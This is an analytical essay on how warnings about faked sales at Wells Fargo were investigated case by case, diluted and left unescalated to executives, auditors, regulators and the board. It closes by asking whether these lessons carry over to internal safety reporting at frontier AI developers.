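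The law might also change where people report. NYU's *Bipartisan Bill Offers Needed Reforms to SEC Whistleblower Program* (2025) argues that the Digital Realty ruling encourages employees to bypass internal compliance and go straight to the SEC, which weakens the internal channel. The incentive is real, and the SEC's rewards add to it, but the argument is based on how employees would be expected to respond, without measuring what they did.

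Wells Fargo's experience suggests that legal incentives have limited influence on whether employees report to their bank or to a regulator. Since 1989, federal law had protected bank employees who went to their regulator, long before the consumer finance law covered reports to the bank. Yet very few employees took their complaints about sales practices to the OCC, while hundreds a year called the bank's EthicsLine, even though the bank could dismiss them. Many may not have known about the statute, or may have found it more natural to complain to the bank.

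## Isolated cases and patterns: how handling reports one by one hid a systemic problem

Hundreds of Wells Fargo employees a year called EthicsLine despite the risk to their jobs, and the bank investigated thousands of allegations. A bank can resolve such a case by finding out whether a particular person broke a rule and deciding what should happen to them, without asking why people in that job keep breaking it. Suppose the bank dismisses a banker for faking an account and hires a replacement with the same daily target. If the replacement is likely to fake accounts too, the bank hasn't addressed the cause.

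To investigate a single report, the bank needs the account records and an interview with the banker. Someone looking for the cause of many such cases has to examine hundreds of them side by side, with their dates, branches and sales targets, and compare the people who cheated with those who didn't. According to Wells Fargo's directors, several of the bank's control functions took a narrow "transactional" approach, dealing with whichever complaint or lawsuit was in front of them.

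### What happened to a report

A group called Internal Investigations received allegations of faked sales from both the hotline and the retail business's own monitoring. Investigators logged each one in a database under a type such as "customer consent", meaning a product sold without the customer's agreement. They examined the evidence, decided whether it proved misconduct and considered whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government. They could recommend dismissal, but others made the final decision.

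The bank normally had to dismiss a banker who had faked a sale. Federal law requires national banks to insure against dishonesty by all their employees, and the insurance does not cover anyone already known to have committed certain dishonest acts. An employment lawyer might assess the risk of a lawsuit before the case was closed. Unless there was clear theft or a customer had complained, nobody regularly checked how the misconduct had affected the customer.

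Much of this worked as intended. The directors found that the investigators seemed independent of the retail business and felt no pressure to drop cases. Most of the dismissed employees admitted what they had done, so wrong verdicts were probably not the main problem.

Bankers often said they had cheated because of sales pressure, but since pressure was no defence, an investigator could record this and move on. One such explanation is also weak evidence, because anyone caught cheating has a motive to blame the boss. When hundreds of people in different states give the same explanation, it is worth checking, but someone has to read the files together to notice the pattern. The directors' lawyers did so only after the scandal broke.

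Looking for a guilty superior would not have helped much either. Junior staff often blamed their branch managers, but only nine of the 1,341 files the lawyers read contained an employee's accusation that a district manager, one level higher, had explicitly directed misconduct. One district manager had told a new employee to do whatever it took to meet the numbers "unless it was downright unethical". Setting a very high target breaks no rule, so investigators looking for rule-breakers will usually stop at the branch.

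Other departments each saw part of the problem. The employment lawyers focused on the cost of lawsuits, which was small. When their head asked for figures in 2013, all the sales-integrity cases of the previous year and a half had settled for less than $1 million. Human resources held records on dismissals, turnover, pay and training, but had no way to combine the information in them about sales practices.

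### Attempts to find the cause

The bank could have found the cause early. In a memo of August 2004, the investigations manager concluded that employees felt unable to meet their goals honestly and that "the incentive to cheat is based on the fear of losing their jobs". The bank had been losing unemployment insurance cases over these dismissals, and judges had criticised its sales incentives. The memo apparently never reached the top executives.

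The memo also reported that two similar banks had revised their incentive programmes and then dismissed far fewer people. This was its most useful evidence, because it suggested what would happen if Wells Fargo changed its goals. The two banks might simply have been catching fewer cheats, but Wells Fargo could have asked them. The manager had written the memo for a task force, which left out the memo's content when it reported to Tolstedt and another senior executive, Patricia Callahan, in December 2004.

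In later years Michael Bacon, the head of investigations, sent figures on the rising number of cases to management. His written reports do not appear to have addressed the root causes or recommended a remedy. He told a colleague that he had repeatedly raised concerns with leaders, who he felt were not addressing them. He refused an interview, so the directors could not establish what he had told executives in person.

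By late 2013 Hope Hardison, the company's head of human resources, was worried that the retail business was firing people without looking for a root cause. Her concern and Callahan's led to the pause in monitoring that winter. But Raphaelson, who had set the sales goals with Tolstedt, led the review of causes. He allowed little input from outside the retail business, and the resulting changes to pay were small. Hardison believed the effort never reached the fundamental cause. Raphaelson was a poor choice to lead the review, though it could have used his evidence, since he knew more than anyone about how the goals worked.

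### Why 1% was not reassuring

After the first *Los Angeles Times* article, Stumpf asked how many people the bank dismissed for sales violations and was told it was about 1% of the retail business's staff each year. He and Tolstedt took this as proof that the vast majority behaved properly. Raphaelson found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. He thought it showed the bank's employees were more ethical than the general population, though he admitted he had no data to support this.

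The 1% included only the people the bank had caught. Working out how many cheated also requires the share of offenders who get caught:

share of staff who offend = share dismissed ÷ share of offenders caught

If the bank dismisses 1% of its staff for misconduct but catches only one offender in ten, then 10% of its staff are offending. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the detection rate, using a hypothetical bank that dismisses 1,000 of its 100,000 employees in a year.

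| Share of offenders caught | Share of staff offending | Offenders not caught |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0 |
| Half | 2% | 1,000 |
| One in ten | 10% | 9,000 |
| One in fifty | 50% | 49,000 |

Stumpf's conclusion that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly is correct only in the first row. He also had a reason to doubt that the bank caught everyone. In May 2015 he wrote that about two thirds of the dismissals were for gaming the bank's monitoring, for example by changing telephone numbers, which he meant as evidence that the bank was not forcing products on customers. But employees changed the numbers so that the bank could not reach customers who might be dissatisfied, and this made misconduct harder to detect.

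The 1% was also an annual rate. The bank recorded 935 dismissals and resignations over sales violations in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012, followed by about 1,000 dismissals in 2013, 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015. The five-year total was well over 5,000, or more than 5% of the workforce if the same 100,000 people had worked there throughout.

Many employees stayed only a short time. Annual turnover in the retail business was at least 30% throughout those years and reached 41% in 2012. Suppose that 35,000 of the 100,000 employees leave each year and the bank replaces them all. If 1,000 of those departures are dismissals for sales violations, then in the long run about 2.9% of the people the bank hires will be dismissed for that reason. If the bank eventually catches one offender in ten, about 29% of its hires cheat at some point. One in ten may be too low for a whole career, because someone who cheats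 for years has more chances of being caught. If the bank catches one in four, about 11% of its hires still cheat at some point.

The continued dismissals also made it less plausible that a few bad employees were to blame. If a small group of dishonest people had caused the trouble, dismissing about 1,000 of them every year should eventually have reduced it. The bank hired so many people that new dishonest employees could have replaced them, but then the executives needed to ask why it kept hiring so many dishonest people.

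Callahan had a better argument. She did not consider 1,000 dismissals a year a "disaster", partly because the business was so large and partly because some were for improper referrals and other fairly minor violations. The mix of offences matters, but selling a product without the customer's consent was the largest type of allegation between 2008 and early 2016, at 39% of the total. Stumpf later acknowledged that 1% was too high.

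### Averages that hid the trouble

Staff surveys also reassured the executives. Stumpf believed that good results from employees and customers reflected well on Tolstedt's leadership. The directors found that the surveys' positive headline figures had contributed to the bank's failure to understand the problem.

An average can look good when problems are concentrated in a few places. If 90% of employees work in regions that score 4.4 out of 5, and the other 10% work in regions that score 2.4, the company's average is 4.2. Executives would need the results by region and branch to see the problem.

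Surveys of current staff also miss the people who have left, and at Wells Fargo about a third of the workforce left every year. Executives could have treated this turnover as a warning, but they compared it with turnover at retailers. In 2012 Raphaelson reported that the bank's turnover was higher than at other financial companies (33% against 28% for tellers in 2010) but significantly lower than at retailers. The falsified telephone numbers biased the customer surveys in a different way.

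### Why the auditors were satisfied

In December 2013, two months after the first newspaper article, Wells Fargo's internal auditors rated the retail business's process for detecting sales violations "Effective". They had examined whether the team handling allegations received them and responded properly, but had not reviewed individual allegations or interviewed bankers to find out why the violations occurred. The auditors later said they were comfortable with the rating because the bank identified violations, investigated them and dismissed the people responsible. One also cited the bank's monitoring, which had uncovered the simulated funding in Los Angeles.

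The rating was defensible as a judgment of how well the bank detected misconduct. But by this standard, more dismissals counted as further proof that detection worked, so a growing problem would not have lowered the rating as long as the bank kept catching people.

A 2012 audit of branch pay had a similar weakness. The auditors found that bonus plans depended largely on sales but were adequately balanced by measures of service and quality. They relied mainly on reading the plans and again did not interview bankers. They could not have learned from the plans that many bankers were more afraid of losing their jobs than eager for a bonus, or that some faked the quality measures too.

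The auditors also rated the retail business's culture "Strong" for 2013 and 2014, based partly on what they saw at committee meetings. Witnesses from the audit department called culture "squishy" and hard to test with their tools.

They believed that the business should find root causes because it knew its own staff and had better access to the data. That division of work is reasonable if the business wants to find the causes, but it also made it easy to assume that somebody else was looking. One auditor who received Bacon's 2012 warning about a spike in serious cases did not follow it up, partly because Bacon had written that his investigators were working with project teams to analyse root causes.

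In its January 2025 decision against the two senior auditors, Julian and McLinko, the OCC noted that their department's manual made its leaders responsible for ensuring that audits identified root causes. McNeil (2022), the judge in the agency's hearing, had concluded in *Recommended Decision* that McLinko failed to identify the root cause in time. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, adopted only part of the judge's recommendations. He accepted the December 2013 audit as sufficient and objected mainly to what came afterwards.

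The department did not audit sales practices in the branches at all from 2014 to 2016. A planned audit of account opening would have covered them, but McLinko approved removing them from its scope in October 2015. He testified that he had never told his team to test whether the sales goals were reasonable. When the bank announced its settlements in September 2016, Julian wrote that he would like to say the auditors had tested for such activity in the retail business, but "I don't think we did".

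The two men argued that they had met the professional standards for internal auditors. Julian also said it had been appropriate to monitor the business without testing its controls while those controls were changing. The Comptroller answered that auditors who followed this reasoning might never test a process that kept changing. Both men settled before any court ruled on the dispute.

### The regulator's missed signals

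In its 2017 review of its supervision of Wells Fargo, the OCC found that its own examiners had also focused too heavily on the bank's processes and too little on the information those processes produced. In 2010, examiners assessed whether the bank's whistleblower process was adequate but did not raise the fact that gaming of sales incentives was the largest category of hotline cases. The next year, they examined complaint handling without testing any complaints or looking for their causes. According to the Treasury inspector general's audit of the OCC, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), examiners also dropped a planned review of the hotline in 2011 because they had reviewed it the year before.

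In 2013, OCC examiners looked at whether the retail business was treating customers unfairly or deceptively. They reviewed how the bank captured and investigated hotline allegations, but did not test any of the allegations. In an internal memo that November, they admitted that they could not fully assess the bank's safeguards because the business was complex and they had too few staff. But in January 2014, after both newspaper articles, they told the bank that they had found nothing in its bonus programme that would encourage aggressive selling. They did not return to the subject until February 2015, when their work on complaints consisted mainly of recording planned changes to the bank's structure and meeting its managers. They concluded that oversight of complaints was satisfactory, although the bank had not yet met the OCC's earlier demand to improve it.

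In March 2010, the OCC first told Wells Fargo to set up a company-wide system for managing complaints, which might have made the pattern visible. The agency postponed its follow-up. In October 2013 it closed the demand, although the bank had not fully corrected the problem, and moved the issue into a broader one. The problem was still unresolved in 2016, when the OCC included it in its formal order against the bank.

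The OCC did no better with reports sent to the agency itself. Its large-bank supervisors received 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices between 2012 and 2016, and the examiners' filing system contained no documentation for eight of them. Three computer systems held information on whistleblower cases. Only one listed every case, but it did not record how they ended. Supervisors had no record of what most of the reports had led to, so they could hardly find a pattern in them.

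Some examiners suspected a connection. In 2010 they wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the bank's goal of selling each household eight products. In 2010 and again in 2012, according to Treasury OIG, they questioned how the sales goals related to the many reports of gaming. But they never required the bank to answer. They later cited competing priorities and limited resources. The agency has since required its examiners to analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year, and a single office now records and tracks the whistleblower cases.

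### What a large number of reports can mean

In 2010, Tolstedt told the examiners that there were many complaints because the bank's culture encouraged them. This could have been true. The number of reports alone could not confirm it or rule it out, but other data can help.

Comparing reports across businesses and subjects can help distinguish widespread misconduct from a greater willingness to speak up. Employees who are unusually willing to speak up should also report more harassment and expense fraud. An August 2013 Wells Fargo presentation, cited by the OCC, showed that the retail business had the most hotline reports per 1,000 employees and that most of those reports concerned sales integrity. Retail staff may have been more willing to speak up than staff elsewhere in the bank, but that would not explain why their reports were mainly about sales.

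If staff were just becoming more willing to report weak suspicions, investigators should confirm a smaller share of allegations. At Wells Fargo, dismissals and resignations rose from about 21% of all sales allegations in the second quarter of 2007 to about 30% in the last quarter of 2013. This is evidence against a surge in trivial complaints, although investigators may have become stricter, or staff may have become more willing to report serious cases.

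Measures that do not depend on reports are better still, such as the share of new accounts that customers put money into, which was falling. From 2008, that share was also below the monthly average every January, when the bank raised its daily sales targets. Customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas, but the bank could have tested that explanation by comparing branches with different targets.

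The most direct test is to ask customers. Suppose the bank contacts 1,000 randomly chosen customers with new accounts, and 20 say they never agreed to one. That suggests about 2% of new accounts are unauthorised. If hotline reports double the following year and the rate stays at 2%, employees have probably become more willing to report. If the rate rises to 4%, the misconduct is growing. The survey would also help the bank estimate how much misconduct it was missing, which it needed to know before taking comfort from the 1%.

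Wells Fargo has since begun automatically emailing customers soon after an account is opened, to confirm that they authorised it. This works only if the bank has the customer's real email address, and some of the bankers it dismissed had replaced customers' addresses with their own.

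## Escalation: what reached executives and directors, and what they did with it

Wells Fargo's investigators and employment lawyers worked out years before the scandal broke that sales pressure was causing the cheating, but they could not lower the sales goals themselves and could only escalate the matter to someone who could.

Escalation can fail because nobody passes the concern on, because people weaken it as they pass it on, or because the recipient does nothing. These failures look alike from outside because the decision-maker carries on as before in each case. Telling them apart requires following the documents from sender to recipient, as the bank's directors and the OCC both did.

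### The memorandum of August 2004

The clearest example of a concern that people failed to pass on is the investigations manager's memo of August 2004, which blamed the cheating on fear over sales goals and proposed reducing the goals. According to the OCC, the manager also described gaming as "geographically consistent corporate-wide", which made it hard to blame a few bad branches. A judge at one unemployment hearing had reportedly told the bank, "You're supposed to be a bank, not a used car lot."

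Wells Fargo's directors found that the memo went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer, Michael Bacon of the investigations group, and human resources staff and the head of sales development in the retail business. Staff discussed it at an off-site meeting on gaming that October. The directors traced the memo no further than December, when the task force left the memo's findings out of its report to Tolstedt and Callahan.

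The chief auditor could easily have raised the memo with the board's audit committee. The audit department, which included the investigators at the time, wrote a quarterly report for the committee. Each recipient of the memo may have assumed that the task force would deal with the matter.

The memo probably would not have changed Tolstedt's mind, because she already knew that sales targets could encourage cheating. It might have changed Callahan's. For years she had thought of gaming as young employees cheating a bonus scheme, with no effect on customers, but the memo described employees opening products that customers had not authorised. Callahan was one of Stumpf's most trusted advisers and worked closely with the board.

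### How reports lost their force

From late 2011 Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail business's risk officer, challenged the wording of the investigators' reports to the audit committee. Bacon told the auditors in July 2012 that this was often "a classic case of minimizing the negative information" meant for senior executives. He also called her a fantastic business partner and said elsewhere that he had become good at answering her objections. It is unclear how much of the wording changed. Risk officers normally question drafts, since investigators can exaggerate too, but most of her objections seem to have sought milder wording.

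Executives could also weaken a report through their choice of words. In September 2012 the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, called the retail business before the Enterprise Risk Management Committee, a group of senior executives that reported the bank's largest risks to the board. He wanted to know whether the emphasis on selling more products was irritating customers and driving staff away. Raphaelson replied that the business was keeping "product/customer mismatch" within "acceptable tolerance rates". By mismatch he meant customers who closed an account, probably after a banker had misjudged their needs. His written presentation did not mention accounts opened without consent. Loughlin recalled that he and most other members were dissatisfied, but the retail business did not return to discuss sales practices until nineteen months later.

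Before that second meeting, in April 2014, Loughlin's staff asked for slides on the current state of the problem. Russ Anderson preferred to cover it orally because regulators could read the slides. The committee would not have learned that the business had dismissed about 1,000 people in 2013 if Loughlin had not asked.

The most damaging omission came in May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued. Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee, wanted a full briefing. Stumpf told the people drafting it to include the number of employees dismissed. Their next draft said about 1% of the branch network's staff had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer asked what the figure was based on, and someone deleted it during a conference call.

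Every participant whom the directors' lawyers interviewed said they could not remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of investigations had defended it and supplied exact numbers: 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The committee heard instead about the 230 people dismissed as a result of one investigation, which is

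230 ÷ (1,229 + 1,293) ≈ 9%

of the total. Several directors left the meeting believing that the problem was largely confined to Southern California.

The written briefing also gave a misleading explanation. According to the OCC, it blamed individual employees on the grounds that only a small percentage had engaged in "outlier behavior". But the retail business had decided for itself how many outliers to look for. About 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding. From July 2014 the business referred only the top 0.01% of them for investigation, and from April 2015 the top 0.05%:

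30,000 × 0.0001 = 3 employees a month

30,000 × 0.0005 = 15 employees a month

A threshold of this kind always produces a small percentage, however common the cheating is, so the result was not evidence about the cause. Some of the 30,000 may have had innocent explanations.

Several people could have corrected the briefing. The general counsel, James Strother, opened the presentation. The OCC alleged that he had known for a year that the retail business dismissed at least 1,000 people annually. It also alleged that Julian, the chief auditor, told the committee his department had found no systemic problem. Stumpf knew the annual figure too but did not attend, and Loughlin was on holiday. Stumpf later agreed under oath that the briefing had misled the board, intentionally or not.

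McNeil, the judge in the OCC's hearing, concluded that Russ Anderson had purposefully failed to escalate what she knew and had misled directors and regulators. Russ Anderson denied the charges and settled with the OCC, so McNeil's conclusion was never reviewed on appeal.

### Departments that deferred to the business they checked

Russ Anderson had this much influence partly because several of the people who should have checked the retail business reported to it.

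| Department | Reported to during the scandal | Reported to afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retail business's risk officer | Head of the retail business, with a secondary line to corporate risk | Chief risk officer, from 2016 |
| Retail business's human resources | Head of the retail business | Corporate human resources, from 2016 |
| Internal Investigations | Audit until 2012, corporate human resources until September 2014, then corporate risk | Part of a new ethics office, from 2017, that reports to the full board at least twice a year |

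Loughlin could question Tolstedt and take a problem to the chief executive or the board, but he could not give her orders. Nobody in his department was specifically responsible for sales practices until 2015.

Loughlin deferred more than the reporting lines required. When two managers on the West Coast told him about heavy sales pressure in September 2012, he suggested that they raise it with their own boss, Lisa Stevens, and then with Tolstedt, the executive who had set the goals. He told Stevens that Tolstedt's order to stop talking to him was "ridiculous", yet he did not present sales practices to the board as a significant risk until early 2014. In his 2013 self-review he wrote, "I should have pushed harder."

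Others held back for similar reasons. According to the OCC, one of the bank's auditors reported in January 2013 that Bacon thought few people wanted to raise the problem with Tolstedt. At the April 2014 meeting, Hope Hardison, the head of human resources, did complain that the retail business seemed to have done nothing. Tolstedt called her afterwards and accused her of bullying the presenters.

By the end of 2014, Loughlin thought the retail business had made real progress. He wrote to Hernandez that there was a "good story" on sales practices, but that the risk committee probably did not want to hear good stories. Hernandez replied that the committee did want to hear about the subject.

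In February 2015 the directors received three reassuring reports. Corporate risk lowered its rating of sales practices from high to medium, the auditors reported that their reviews had found the controls effective, and Hardison and Loughlin advised that nobody's pay for 2014 should be cut. But these judgments were not independent. The OCC alleged that the advice on pay relied explicitly on the auditors' findings, and the auditors had in turn been reassured by the retail business's own detection of cheating.

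Suppose that each of three departments has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If they judge independently, all three will miss it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If two of them adopt the third's conclusion, all three will miss it 30% of the time. The board receives three reports either way, and can't tell the difference unless it asks each department what it checked for itself.

### What the board's papers contained

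The audit committee's quarterly papers mentioned sales misconduct in two places. One was a section on money laundering and related crimes, which counted the suspicious activity reports the bank had filed with the government. In 2009 these reports fell into 21 categories, and faked sales came under "False Statement". The other was the auditors' own long report, which covered investigations of staff and calls to the hotline. The papers listed faked sales alongside embezzlement, expense fraud and tellers who had forced their cash drawers to balance.

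Most quarterly packages since 2005 contained an executive overview, but these overviews mentioned sales conduct only twice. From 2013 the packages opened with a page of highlights, which never mentioned it. The full board received a separate quarterly list of the bank's top risks, usually 20 to 40, which did not include sales practices before 2014.

The directors received the information and did not act on it, but the people who prepared the papers had done little to show them why it mattered. A director would have had to notice that one kind of staff offence kept growing and then ask why. Wells Fargo's directors found the lack of emphasis unsurprising because the sums were too small to affect the bank's accounts, an audit committee's main concern. That helps explain how the papers were laid out, although the same committee also reviewed operational risk and legal compliance.

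A more useful report could have been just as short. In November 2015 the committee learned that sales violations made up about a quarter of internal investigations and that investigators confirmed fraud or a breach of policy in 75% of those cases. Those two figures show that the problem was large and most of the allegations were sound.

Some senior executives had less excuse than the audit committee, if the OCC's account is right, because they had been explicitly told to look for this problem. In July 2011 the Federal Reserve had penalised the bank's parent company and a lending subsidiary, Wells Fargo Financial, whose employees had broken rules to meet sales targets or earn bonuses. According to the OCC, the bank then set up a committee of executives to make sure that the same causes were not at work elsewhere. In August 2013 this committee learned that investigators had examined more than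 7,000 hotline complaints, that about half concerned sales violations, and that such cases were increasing. Strother and Julian were both on the committee, and the OCC alleged that neither took meaningful action.

### The dispute over what the board knew

The directors maintain that nobody identified sales practices to them as a noteworthy risk before February 2014. But the OCC's *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review*, published in April 2017, nine days after the directors' report, states that the board had regularly received reports since 2005 showing that sales violations accounted for more hotline cases and dismissals than any other subject.

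The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the OCC and the directors are almost certainly describing the same papers. The OCC was referring to "Audit & Security" reports, and the directors use that name for the department that wrote the auditors' quarterly report. DS News quotes another passage of the review that places the information in the audit committee's reports. The directors emphasise how little prominence the papers gave the subject, while the OCC's point is that they included it.

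News coverage blurred this distinction. Fortune's *Even the Watchdog Overseeing Wells Fargo Blew It* (2017) reported that the board "was alerted" in 2005, while Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices* said only that the board had received information. "Alerted" implies that someone drew the board's attention to a problem, and by the directors' account nobody did.

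Still, if the papers showed that sales violations were the largest category year after year, the directors had good reason to ask about them. The OCC was in a weak position to criticize them, since its own examiners had not followed up on the same reports. In January 2020 the agency alleged that none of the five people it was charging had ever escalated the problem to the board or to the OCC. That allegation is consistent with its review only if escalating a problem takes more than including it in a long report. This standard is sensible, but it makes the directors' ignorance easier to excuse.

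The directors had a more serious conflict of interest, because the scandal happened while they were in charge, and they both commissioned the inquiry and approved its report. Hernandez, one of the four directors who oversaw the inquiry, appears in the report as the board's sharpest critic of Tolstedt. The same four were considering whether the board should accept shareholders' demands for legal action over the scandal. According to Fox Business, the board also faced a vote of confidence the week after the OCC published its review.

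The directors said they should have centralised risk management earlier, insisted on concrete plans from 2014 onwards, and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. They did not criticise how they had read the audit committee's papers.

Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, accuses the directors of largely ignoring their own central role. Bloxham, who runs a firm that advises boards, says an investment firm asked the board in 2004 to review executive pay because of abusive sales practices. The board refused and said the bank had "comprehensive monitoring and audit procedures". That request concerned lending, not fake accounts. She also notes that sales pressure was employees' most common complaint about the bank on Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers. The directors could have read those complaints without relying on management.

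Stumpf, who had chaired the board since 2010, knew roughly how many people the retail business dismissed each year. The outside directors did not know, and they depended on him and his colleagues for information.

Even the outside directors knew more by the summer of 2016 than their surprise that September suggests. In May, the audit committee received accurate totals for the two previous years, 1,327 and 960. Their sum, 2,287, is about 43% of the 5,300 that the directors say they first learned of from the settlements.

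### Whether the leaders already knew enough

The history of these reports may not matter if the bank's leaders knew enough all along and would not give up a profitable way of selling. The OCC argued forcefully that this was true of them. The retail business produced 55% to 60% of the company's profits between 2010 and 2016, and Stumpf compared it to Rome because all roads in the company led to and from it. A former head of security testified that the misconduct lasted so long because the bank was doing very well.

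Some internal emails support the OCC. In August 2012 a member of Raphaelson's team wrote to him and Tolstedt about "slippage", the bank's word for products that customers cancelled or never used. He distinguished honest mistakes from dishonest sales, and warned that if enforcement became "too onerous" staff would attempt far fewer sales. Many witnesses recalled that Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. These executives were weighing bad sales against good ones, and they would have learned little from another hotline report.

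A leader can know about bad sales without accepting that the sales goals caused fraud. Leaders who fail to act may not know the facts, may avoid finding them out, or may know them but disagree about what they mean. All three happened at Wells Fargo, sometimes with the same person.

The outside directors knew little about the scale of the misconduct. They were angry when they heard about 230 dismissals, and the bank brought in outside consultants soon afterwards.

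The monitoring thresholds look more like avoidance. A former head of the bank's financial crimes department testified that he told Russ Anderson that such strict thresholds controlled only how many employees the bank identified and did nothing about the risk. She replied that looser ones would produce more cases than the staff could reasonably handle. This may have been true, and a manager with a heavy workload can avoid learning about a problem without planning to hide it. The thresholds still kept anyone from finding out how common the cheating was.

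Stumpf seems to have disagreed sincerely, at least in part. In his private email to Sloan in May 2015, he wrote that "right will win and we are right", and he had little reason to pretend to a close colleague. That summer he challenged Tolstedt to try running the business without sales goals, and according to the OCC she objected. The chief operational risk officer also knew about the 1,000 dismissals a year and considered the number low and stable for such a large business. But Stumpf's disagreement was also partly avoidance, because he never investigated whether his optimism was justified.

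More information can help a decision-maker who doesn't know about a problem. If she is avoiding the facts, someone outside the business needs to decide what it measures and where it sets the thresholds. If she has the facts and disagrees, the concern has to go to someone who can overrule her.

The OCC's objection is therefore strong for Tolstedt and Raphaelson, who did not need a better channel to learn that the goals were causing trouble. It is weaker for the board, which could have overruled them but did not know how many people the bank was dismissing. It is uncertain whether the outside directors would have acted on that number. They pushed to end the sales goals after the settlements revealed it, but the public and Congress learned it the same day, so the directors may have been responding to the outcry.

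In May 2016 the audit committee had accurate figures in private, yet the goals stayed in place for another four months, which counts against the directors. However, they were already discussing Tolstedt's replacement, and the figures showed a fall of about 30% in a year, which a hopeful reader could take as a sign that the problem was under control. Nobody sent the board an accurate report in 2012, when the numbers were still rising and no newspaper had yet reported them. Such a report would have been a much better test of the board's willingness to act.

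## Does the comparison with AI developers hold?

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has no tellers or branch sales targets. The argument for applying the banks' experience to such companies runs as follows:

1. Bank employees had warnings of serious trouble and often reported them, but this did not change decisions.
2. The causes were structural. They lay in what the banks rewarded and in who depended on whom, and they were not special to banking.
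3. AI developers share these causes. They are under commercial pressure, defer to the leaders who bring out products, give staff equity that they could lose, and bind them to confidentiality.
4. AI developers' internal reporting channels therefore risk failing in the same way.

The comparison supports the conclusion that a risk exists, but not an estimate of its size, because investigators studied these banks after things had gone wrong, and such cases cannot show how often warnings fail.

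The evidence that bank staff gave warnings is strong, at least for Wells Fargo and TD Bank, whose own records and admissions confirm it. It is less clear whether the reasons those warnings failed apply outside banking. Wells Fargo's insurance rules encouraged it to treat each faked sale as a question of personal guilt, and it had thousands of similar cases it could have compared. AI developers have no such rules and will seldom have so many cases.

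Warnings stopped higher up at Wells Fargo because the people meant to check its retail business depended on that business for their jobs or their information. Any company could end up organised this way. Surveys also find that fear and a sense of futility keep people silent in many industries.

AI developers won't necessarily do worse than banks, even if they have fewer checks. Banks had government examiners and three layers of internal checks and still failed, and at Wells Fargo the checks were part of the problem because each department took comfort from the others' work. A company with fewer checks will catch less misconduct, but its executives may also be less likely to assume that somebody else is looking.

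### What AI developers share with the banks

Commercial pressure is the easiest of the shared causes to document. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic in 2024, said that OpenAI's safety culture had taken "a back seat to shiny products". About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, all within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Mira Murati, a senior executive who also left later, often had to settle arguments between the safety researchers and a more commercially minded team.

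Those arguments count against the claim that staff defer to product leaders. Few people at Wells Fargo wanted to bring up concerns about the sales goals with Tolstedt, whereas OpenAI's researchers seem to have objected often enough that someone had to settle the disputes. This claim has the weakest evidence of the four. Safety staff can still lose such arguments regularly, and people who keep losing them tend to leave.

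AI staff have much more to lose in equity than a branch banker has in bonuses. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned, because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo's case also shows that the threat of losing equity does not always silence staff, and an employee who is already rich can more easily take that risk.

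Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, who published an open letter in June 2024 called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details. They may have withheld details to avoid breaking the agreements, but readers still had little to judge.

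A later dispute resembles the retaliation cases at Wells Fargo. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger legal protection, see the case as part of a pattern. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish which account is true. Knowing how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct would help.

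An October 2026 survey suggests that silence is very common in the AI industry. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

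This is weak evidence about frontier developers. "AI workers" is a broad label, and most people it could cover don't work on the most capable models. The question also counts someone who once let an inflated accuracy figure pass the same as someone who kept quiet about a danger, and either of them may have told a manager the next day. A marketing agency also has an interest in a striking number. Even if the figure is accurate, it is unremarkable, because Milliken and colleagues found a similar share in their interviews about everyday workplace concerns.

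### Where the comparison is weaker

Most of the warnings at the banks concerned something that had already happened and that somebody could check, such as whether a customer had agreed to an account. A safety concern at an AI developer is a belief that an AI system, or a decision about it, could cause serious harm. It may involve no broken rule and no harm so far. The employee is making a forecast that a reasonable manager may disagree with.

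Suppose a company's safety staff think a release has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, while its executives think the chance is 1%. Both agree that the harm would cost thirty times as much as delaying the release. On the staff's estimate, the expected cost of going ahead is

0.10 × 30 = 3 delays

so the company should wait. On the executives' estimate it is

0.01 × 30 = 0.3 delays

so the company should go ahead. In this example the warning has reached the executives and they have understood it. A better reporting channel would change nothing unless it also changed somebody's estimate.

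Experience settles such a disagreement slowly. If the staff are right, ten releases of this kind will all turn out harmless 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If the executives are right, they will do so 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time. After ten harmless releases, an observer who had started out undecided between the two estimates should still give the staff's a chance of

0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.90) = 0.28

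or 28%. Wells Fargo could have learned far more, far sooner, by telephoning its customers.

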